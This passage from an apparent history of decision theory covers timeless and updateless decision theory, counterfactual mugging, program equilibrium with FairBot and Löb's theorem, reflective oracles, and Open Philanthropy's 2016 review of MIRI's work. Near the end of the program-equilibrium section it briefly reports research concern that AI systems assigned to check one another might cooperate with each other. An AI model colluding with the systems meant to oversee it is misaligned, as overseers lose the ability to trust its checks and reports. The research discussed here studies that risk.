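### Timeless decision theory

Eighteen months later the theory was still unpublished, although people on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started in February 2009, regularly referred to it. One of them complained that others were discussing TDT as though they knew what it was. Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't saved everyone a lot of guessing by mentioning that it mainly concerned logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary for readers who already knew the background.

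Yudkowsky's argument starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone can know the exact physical state of both machines without knowing the answer. If she then learns that the Mars display shows 56,088, she will conclude that the Venus display does too. Standard causal diagrams don't allow this inference, because they treat the two displays as independent once she knows everything that affects each machine. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of the calculation, with an arrow from it to each display.

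An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation. TDT tells her to choose as if settling the output of that calculation, wherever anyone or anything carries it out. In the notation used earlier for CDT, the value of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(this computation outputs *a*)) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Where CDT sets the agent's physical act, TDT sets the output of the computation, and anything that depends on that output changes with it.

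In Newcomb's problem, the predictor made the forecast by working out what the agent's reasoning would produce, so the forecast depends on the output of that reasoning. Timeless decision theory (TDT) therefore gives the same expected utilities as evidential decision theory (EDT), and the agent takes one box. The two theories disagree about the smoking case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion doesn't depend on the output of the smoker's deliberation, so setting that output to "smoke" doesn't change her chance of having the lesion, and TDT recommends smoking. TDT also recommends cooperating with an exact copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players' choices are outputs of the same computation.

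Yudkowsky claimed that TDT correctly solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also said it gave no general way to draw the diagram when one computation only resembles another, or reasons about it abstractly without running it. This is a large gap, because people predict their friends' choices without running their friends' brains.

A commenter on the summary found a game in which a TDT agent would rather be a CDT agent. Omega sets up a one-round prisoner's dilemma among several TDT programs and one program that the player submits. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. The TDT programs can read the submitted program, and each is equally likely to face it or another TDT program.

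Suppose the player submits a CDT program. Each TDT program calculates that cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, since the other TDT programs will do the same and the CDT program will defect. Defecting is worth 1, because the other TDT programs would defect too. So the TDT programs cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. Any player who cares about the score, including one who follows TDT, should therefore submit CDT.

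Yudkowsky replied that the game was outside the class of problems TDT was built for, because the other programs responded to how the player's program reasons as well as to what it does. He suggested that these programs might defect against everyone whenever someone submits a CDT program, to discourage people from submitting one. But then it matters which side settles its policy first, and he had no answer to that.

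Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, finally set out the theory in a paper, which his own institute published.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, six days before Yudkowsky's summary. He wrote that there seemed to be little hope of seeing TDT in print any time soon, so he tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

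Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program, S, that knows its own code. S receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points. S's choice of output for a given input determines what happens wherever the world gives it that input, and wherever something predicts or copies it. For each possible output, S estimates how the world would run and how good the result would be by its own preferences, then returns the best output.

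An ordinary agent uses her observations to rule out the worlds she cannot be in, then chooses the best act for the worlds that remain. Dai's program skips the first step and ignores a world only if the program's output for this input makes no difference there.

The original version of updateless decision theory was flawed because it chose an output for each input separately. Suppose someone copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Both win a prize if they choose differently. The best choice for each copy depends on what the other chooses, so neither choice can be settled separately. In February 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. The policy "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and its reverse both win, and the copies will follow the same one if they share a way of breaking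 ties.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the revised version formally. It works in three steps.

1. List every policy *f*.
2. Before looking at the input, calculate the expected utility of each policy, EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*). Here *E* is a possible history of the world, U(*E*) is its value, and M(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent's starting beliefs make that history if she follows *f*. Call the best policy *f*\*.
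3. When an input *X* arrives, do *f*\*(*X*).

In the third step, the agent only looks up an answer. She never compares acts again, and in that sense she never updates.

An updateless agent still learns from evidence. In Dai's example, she must predict the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. A policy assigns a prediction to every sequence of colors she might have seen. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is always to give red a probability equal to the proportion of red among the balls left. After one red ball that is 4/9, the same probability an updating agent would give. The two kinds of agent agree whenever an agent's action after one observation doesn't affect her payoff after a different one.

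### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, had already described a case where they disagree in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In it, Omega, which always tells the truth, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns this after the coin has landed tails. Omega will never come back, so paying cannot earn her a reputation or a second chance.

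UDT compares the policies as they looked before the toss:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

So she pays. Someone who updates first knows the coin landed tails and gives heads a probability of 0. For her, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. The two calculations differ only in the probability of heads, the only case in which being willing to pay earns anything.

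With these stakes, paying is the better policy if Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, and it is unclear what TDT recommends. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that these agents would agree to the deal if asked in advance. A program that followed CDT or EDT would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself, which the page argues is dangerous in an advanced AI system.

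Nesov admitted that paying seems absurd once the coin has landed. An agent who had heard about the game beforehand could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing, but this agent had no warning. Nesov also asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Otherwise, one could easily justify paying by saying that another version of the agent might really get the $10,000.

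A commenter defended paying by imagining the opposite toss. Omega arrives and says that it would have handed over $10,000, but its simulation of the agent refused to pay. Anyone would then wish she were the kind of person who pays, and wanting to be that kind of person means paying when the time comes. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *refuse* Omega. If the agent might meet either, and the chance of meeting No-mega is *p*, then a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or 31%, by entering the payment as $1,000.)

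UDT doesn't always recommend paying. Its recommendation depends on how likely the agent thought the various games were at the start, and she must keep using those probabilities even after she sees which game she is in. One participant asked why anybody would use her old beliefs when she has better ones. Defenders can answer that an agent who uses the new ones will predictably end up with less money on average. Both points seem correct, and calculating average winnings doesn't settle which matters more to rationality.

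### Similar ideas in philosophy

Academic philosophers had been defending related views since at least the 1980s. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that a rational person would want to be disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, and that if the disposition is rational, so is acting on it. The commenter used the same step, from the best disposition to the right act, to defend paying Omega. But Gauthier was trying to ground morality in self-interest, so he concentrated on bargains between people who can partly see each other's character. He didn't treat the agent as a computation, and he didn't need a general theory of predictors.

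Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) is closer to UDT in one respect. It defends "resolute choice", in which a person adopts the best available plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently had she reached a later step without a plan. Resolute choice would have her pay Omega if she had considered the game beforehand. UDT goes further and asks her to follow the plan she would have made, even if she had never considered the game.

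John Leslie anticipated part of TDT in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (*Mind*, 1991). In his example, a person who kills a bird with a stone thereby ensures that their perfect clone kills one too. According to a commenter on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

Justin Fisher's undated manuscript *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* recommends that an agent act on whichever disposition does best. Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2011) argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box. In Schwarz's account, Spohn thinks that people should bind themselves to taking one box before they know whether they will ever face the problem. Spohn thus supports one-boxing within a causal theory, which neither Yudkowsky nor Dai tried to do.

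*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) contains the closest match to UDT. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves to a plan. Meacham showed that this principle has surprising consequences for other debates and concluded that philosophers should reject it. He considered an alternative rule, under which an agent follows the overall strategy that was best according to her initial beliefs. This rule is almost identical to the second and third steps of UDT. Dai's version adds that the strategy belongs to a program, so it also determines what happens wherever a copy or a predictor runs that program.

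Meacham and Dai seem to have reached the idea separately. A draft of Meacham's paper is dated 20 May 2009, about twelve weeks before Dai's post, and Dai's post doesn't mention any of these philosophers. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote on a blog in 2007 about discussions with Joshua Von Korff, who had a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking case. According to a comment under Nesov's post, Von Korff had also come up with an earlier version of Nesov's puzzle, counterfactual mugging.

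Yudkowsky's 2010 paper discusses McClennen's resolute choice and cites Drescher, but its references don't include Gauthier, Fisher, Meacham or Spohn (whose article came out a year later). A later text, quoted in the *Timeline of decision theory*, says that choosing by policy "follows in the wake of" a 1994 paper by Gauthier, and describes Meacham's procedure as similar to Dai's. Yet when Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT), he complained, among other things, that it mentioned neither Fisher nor Gauthier.

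The subject did not keep such ideas out of universities and journals. Cambridge University Press published McClennen, *Philosophical Studies* published Meacham and *Synthese* published Spohn. Marion Ledwig had written a doctoral thesis on Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky recommended the thesis to his readers as a good summary of the existing theories. These examples are weaker evidence of how philosophers would have treated the same ideas from someone without a university post, or a theory whose formula depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Publication also did not persuade most decision theorists.

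### Why the authors worked outside universities

The reasons participants gave were mostly about time and formalities. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky blamed his slow writing and mentioned no application or rejection. In a later comment he repeated what he called a standing offer to write a thesis on Newcomb-like problems if a university would let him do so without years of classes. Others replied that some British universities award research degrees without coursework, but would be unlikely to admit someone with neither a first degree nor very impressive alternative credentials. So he faced a real barrier, but it would have applied to a thesis on any subject.

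Yudkowsky had intellectual reasons for not submitting a paper too. He thought philosophers had been too ready to accept that rational people lose, and in his summary of TDT he promised some "concluding chiding" on the subject. He also wanted a theory that could be programmed, while philosophers usually wanted an account of what a person ought to do. He could still have submitted a paper, but both differences made a sympathetic referee less likely.

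Dai doesn't say in his post why he chose a forum, but it was what he was used to. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* summarises his output from 1994 onwards under a series of mailing lists, followed by LessWrong and its wiki.

Scott Aaronson, an academic computer scientist, also published on his blog rather than in a journal. He thought he had found a new argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and said in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that he was going to write it up for a philosophy journal, "but what fun is that?"

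Working this way was quick, and the comments on the TDT summary show that it could produce serious criticism. But it left much of the work hard to find, and some of it wasn't public. In April 2010 Drescher described a new problem for these theories, "agent simulates predictor", on a private mailing list for decision theory, and outsiders could not read about it until Vladimir Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in May 2011. The *Timeline of decision theory* lists, with a question mark, an attempt to hire a philosophy professor to write up TDT among the events it has yet to cover.

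### UDT after 2012

Drescher's problem has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with a logical fact in place of the coin. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast. Once she knows it, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so a predictor who foresees this reasoning leaves the opaque box empty. Refusing to update on what she sees doesn't help, because she learned the forecast by thinking. She would have to choose her policy before thinking too much, but UDT doesn't specify how much thinking she should do first.

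Dai had allowed for this difficulty from the start. His 2009 post gives the program a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the consequences of each output, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one. He called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder. In 2011 he sent the private list a proposal for a revised theory, UDT2, which reached public forums only in 2013 and 2014.

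UDT continued to influence research after 2012, the year that Rice's timeline labels "stagnation?". In 2017, FDT adopted UDT's idea of choosing a policy. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report in the own series of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies UDT to Sleeping Beauty and other anthropic problems, in which people are unsure which observer they are. It describes its theory as "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and FDT.

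Supporters of updateless decision theory (UDT) have tried to make it easier to accept. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) tells readers to think of themselves as all their copies at once until they learn which one they are. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a later forum post, suggests leaving decision theory unchanged and explaining the same behavior as cooperation with one's past self, which is close to McClennen's theory of resolute choice.

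People on the forums were still citing the original posts in 2025 and 2026. For example, a March 2026 comment linked to Dai's post while discussing the independence axiom, which is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle.

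## Game theorists and programs that read each other's code, 2004–2020

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Some game theorists and computer scientists had already obtained the same cooperation under the ordinary theory of choice by changing the game. In their version, each player submits a program to play on her behalf, and each program can read the other's code.

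### Programs that recognise copies of themselves

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*, the journal that had printed the debate about the absent-minded driver. He took from John von Neumann the point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to open some private disk space to the public. Opening it counts as cooperating, and with simple numbers the payoffs to each player are:

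| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose both programmers submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 2. A programmer who submits anything else will face a program that defects, so she gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own program. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since if one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit the same program.

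A player's choice of program has an ordinary causal effect on how the other player's program behaves, because that program reads hers. She doesn't have to think that her choice settles what a copy of her will do. A follower of causal decision theory who expected to meet Tennenholtz's program would submit the same program.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with finitely many players and strategies. Folk theorems in economics had already shown that players who meet repeatedly can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. A program can carry the same threat in a game played only once. It compares every other player's program with its own, plays its part in an agreed outcome if they all match, and otherwise punishes the player whose program differs. The punishment holds her to her "threat point", the lowest payoff the others can force on her when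 she responds as well as possible. Any outcome that gives every player at least her threat point is therefore a program equilibrium.

In the disk-space game the threat point is 1, which allows some lopsided outcomes. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, the first owner averages 1 and the second 2.5, and neither gains by deviating. The theorem doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes the players will settle on.

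In the 1980s, before Tennenholtz, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that looks for its own text, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). But other researchers built on Tennenholtz's version. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a folk theorem for a more general kind of commitment in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2010, and Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes published a related theory of contracts in *Econometrica* in 2012. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, from the 2009 TARK conference, allowed programs with loops and reduced a player's payoff according to how long her program ran.

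The copy-matching program, which Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot, defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the two programs implement the same idea in different languages or differ only by a comment that has no effect on what the program does. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but would have to think of them all in advance. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent works the same way, each will wait forever for the other.

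### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and five co-authors, including Yudkowsky, developed their answer at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express claims about what a program will do and about what PA itself can prove.

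FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since no proof of cooperation exists. Its behavior against another FairBot is much less obvious. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Vladimir Slepnev, the LessWrong contributor who had published Drescher's problem, showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

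Write □φ for the statement "PA has a proof of φ", and ⊢ φ to mean that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true," then PA can prove φ. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, yet PA can prove this about a particular statement only if it can prove the statement itself.

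The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ". If PA proves ψ, it can also prove that it proves ψ, and from these two facts it can derive φ. By the theorem's assumption, φ is then true. So if PA proves ψ, then φ is true. This statement is equivalent to ψ, so PA has now proved ψ, and φ is therefore provable too.

Now take two FairBots, which may have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of these lines:

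1. □A → B, because the second program cooperates if it finds a proof that the first does.
2. □B → A, for the same reason with the programs reversed.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first three lines.

Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of φ, so PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds its proof and cooperates, since FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists.

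The argument depends only on what the programs do, so they can be written in different languages. They can also search for proofs in different logical systems, as long as the systems have enough in common. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues found a fault in FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. To readers who might admire this, they offered the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, so she could describe it as having cooperated with her, but nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

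They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The test involves a third program because, once PA has proved that FairBot will cooperate with some program, that program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by looking only at how each treats it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

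PrudentBot's second test also requires a slightly stronger logical system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot means proving that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove this itself, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else. Game theorists had run into similar obstacles around 1990, when Luca Anderlini and David Canning studied players who can read each other's code. The commenter who found a game in which a TDT agent would rather be a CDT agent also relied on being able to reward or punish programs for how they reason.

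FairBot does, however, fill part of a gap that Yudkowsky admitted in TDT, because in one game it reasons about another computation without running it. The FairBot paper cites alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory as inspiration. It is cautious about using the work, which assumes that programs exchange code perfectly reliably and can carry out extremely long computations. It also says that similar programs would not resolve games with several good outcomes, where the players have to bargain over which to choose. A version listing the authors in a different order appeared at a 2014 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

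### Limited proofs and simulations

When FairBot is written as a formula of arithmetic, its choice depends on whether a proof of any length exists. A real program must stop searching at some point, or it would never defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues noted that logicians knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and left readers to construct the programs. Andrew Critch (2016), a mathematician then at MIRI, worked out a version suited to such programs.

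His FairBot searches for proofs of up to *k* characters, so two such programs can cooperate only if a proof that they will do so fits within *k* characters. The proof fits if *k* is large enough, because the argument from Löb's theorem refers to each program's search without carrying it out. A proof that followed the search step by step would be far too long, since the search covers an enormous number of texts. The proof from Löb's theorem grows with *k* mainly because it has to write down *k* itself, and even a limit of a million characters takes only seven digits to write.

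Critch's theorem concerns a series of statements *p*(*k*), one for each *k*, and a limit on proof length, *f*(*k*), that grows fast enough as *k* increases. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some number, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof no longer than *f*(*k*). Then the system proves *p*(*k*) itself for every *k* above some possibly larger number. Critch published the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

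The same reasoning can also lead programs to defect. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect sounds more generous than FairBot, but if A and B stand for defecting in the four lines above, the argument shows that two of these programs defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, described several surprising results like this one and listed ten open problems. (Russell had earlier proposed bounded optimality with Subramanian.) They had institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

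Caspar Oesterheld found a way for programs to cooperate without proofs. His program, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's choice. When two of these programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first, and so on until one cooperates outright. All the programs above it then copy that choice, so both players cooperate. With ε at 1%, the chain averages 100 steps. Someone who submits "always defect" against this program will average 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, when cooperating would have earned her 2. The article appeared in *Theory and Decision*, where Howard had published his copy-matching program thirty years earlier.

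Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that his program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. His simulation method is harder to use with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the simulations multiply. Vincent Conitzer directs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies cooperation among AI agents.

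Forum users looked for alternatives to Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* discusses a lemma by James Payor that seems easier to extend to reasoners who are fairly confident rather than certain. It also notes that a small difference between two reasoning systems can prevent cooperation that relies on Löb's theorem, even if both systems are very probably sound.

More recent work applies these ideas to AI agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' policies approximately. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues are concerned that AI systems assigned to check one another might cooperate instead. They determined what happens when FairBot's limited version meets the program that cooperates unless it can prove defection, one of the problems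 Critch and his co-authors had left open, and verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean. They then drop the assumption that programs see each other's full code and give each one only a probability distribution over what the other might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

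MIRI researchers also addressed an older problem, about players who can't read each other's code and have to learn how their opponents behave. In *Econometrica* in 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who meet repeatedly, start with beliefs about one another's strategies, update those beliefs by the laws of probability and always choose the best response to them. They showed that play approaches an equilibrium if each player's starting beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. They called this condition a grain of truth.

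A player's best response may be a strategy that nobody's beliefs allow for. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, which might never come, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs allow for what the other actually does, which is called having a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider possible. Adding it changes their beliefs, and therefore the best response. Earlier work by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young had proved that certain reasonable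 requirements on the set of strategies could not all hold at once.

What the players need is a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed one with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A question consists of a program T, an input *x* and a number *p*, and asks whether T outputs 1 on *x* with probability greater than *p*. The oracle:

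- answers yes if T outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*;
- answers no if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*;
- may otherwise give either answer, or choose at random.

The third case prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Its probability of outputting 1 then equals *p*, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A player in a guessing game solves the same problem by tossing a coin.

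The set consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute. A player's beliefs about the others are a weighted average of programs in this set, and a program with the oracle can compute that average. To choose between two actions worth V₁ and V₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, the player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than ½. The oracle answers yes if the first action is better and no if the second is better. If they are equally good, it may answer at random, and either action will do. So the best response also belongs to the set, and every player has a grain of truth.

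No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues proved that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when they have settled. They called the solution purely theoretical but suggested it could lead to practical methods.

The grain of truth is also not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the first plays heads, heads, tails over and over and the second always plays heads, the first wins two-thirds of the time and the second wins one-third. Either could win every time by changing strategy, but if each starts out almost certain that any other behaviour will bring a payoff of zero forever, neither will try it. Players can solve this by picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely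 they think it is, acting on it for a while and then picking again. This makes them experiment enough for play to approach an equilibrium in any game a computer could run.

Leike, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, included the solution in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The shorter paper, written with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI, appeared at the conference Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The oracles had appeared in 2015 in the proceedings of two conferences, Logic, Rationality, and Interaction and Artificial General Intelligence. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improved the proofs and used the same methods to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

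### How economists responded

Economists have published a great deal about program equilibrium, but next to nothing about timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) or functional decision theory (FDT). There is no sign that proponents of these theories submitted them to an economics journal, so the lack of response does not mean that economists rejected them.

Economists had considered the intuition behind TDT. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Howard's version of the argument compares them to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum, much like Yudkowsky's two calculators. The economist Ken Binmore disagreed in 1987. He argued that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and compared one who can't to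 a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that his play would have won against correct opponents. This is a good objection to cooperating just because you assume the other player thinks like you. It has less force against FairBot, which checks whether its opponent will cooperate. PrudentBot even exploits CooperateBot's bad play, as Binmore thought a rational player should.

One likely reason for the silence is that economists don't need a new theory of choice to explain this kind of cooperation. Tennenholtz explained it by changing what the players can do, and economists can analyse the new game with their usual methods. UDT offers no such model, because it relies on Dai's unbuilt mathematical subroutine.

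Participants have given their own reasons. Critch and his co-authors argued that game theory was still poorly equipped to study program equilibria, because even the outcome of a single game could be counterintuitive. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, called Löb's theorem and reflective oracles "strange tools to use in game theory" and said that MIRI deliberately chose problems that established methods didn't suit. Its researchers published the results mainly in logic and artificial intelligence, where few economists would have seen them.

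## Computer scientists and logical uncertainty, 2013–2017

Economists hardly commented on MIRI's work, but computer scientists judged some of it in detail because a possible funder asked them to referee it in 2016. Most of the work they read was about logical uncertainty.

MIRI had grown since it turned to technical research in 2013. By autumn 2016, it had seven researchers on staff, seven more on contract, and a budget of about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014. Soares had set it the target of a "fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020, which he admitted was very ambitious. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which considers every world that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the best expected results. It would need unlimited computing power and, like Alexei with his video game, it is not part of any world it considers.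 A naturalized version would have to work for an agent in Emmy's position.

### How Open Philanthropy ran the review

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. MIRI submitted five:

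- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar from Interactive Theorem Proving
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor
- logical induction, a result that MIRI had not yet written up

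Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Two outsiders reviewed each paper except the one on proof checking, which had one. That makes seven reviews from eight people, a difference Open Philanthropy doesn't explain. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so no outsider reviewed it. Instead, MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy program officer responsible for AI risk.

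Outside reviewers mainly assessed whether each paper was sound and new, and how long it would take someone else to get the same results. The advisers also considered whether the work would make AI safer. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone involved in the decision then met for a day to discuss it.

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. He gave rough odds that an outside reviewer would consider each paper good, bad or "meh":

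| Work | Soares's forecast | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | 10% good, 65% meh, 25% bad | Impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% good, 35% meh, 40% bad | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% good, 60% meh, 20% bad | Sound, but not very interesting |
| Online learning | 8% good, 57% meh, 35% bad | Gaps in a proof, and little that was new |
| Logical induction | None | No outside review |

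### The proof-checking paper

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper concerns software that replaces itself. A program might install a new version of itself only if given a proof that the new version is safe. The new version should be able to check proofs about the version after that, and so on. The obvious design, in which every version trusts proofs in the same logical system, fails because a version would have to prove its own system reliable, which Gödel's result about consistency rules out.

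Their solution gives each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. Each version assumes that a certain number of extremely large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. A version that assumes *n* + 1 of these sets, one inside another, can trust whatever follows from assuming *n* of them. A program that starts with ten can therefore approve about ten generations of updates. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method in HOL, a logic for proofs that a computer can check.

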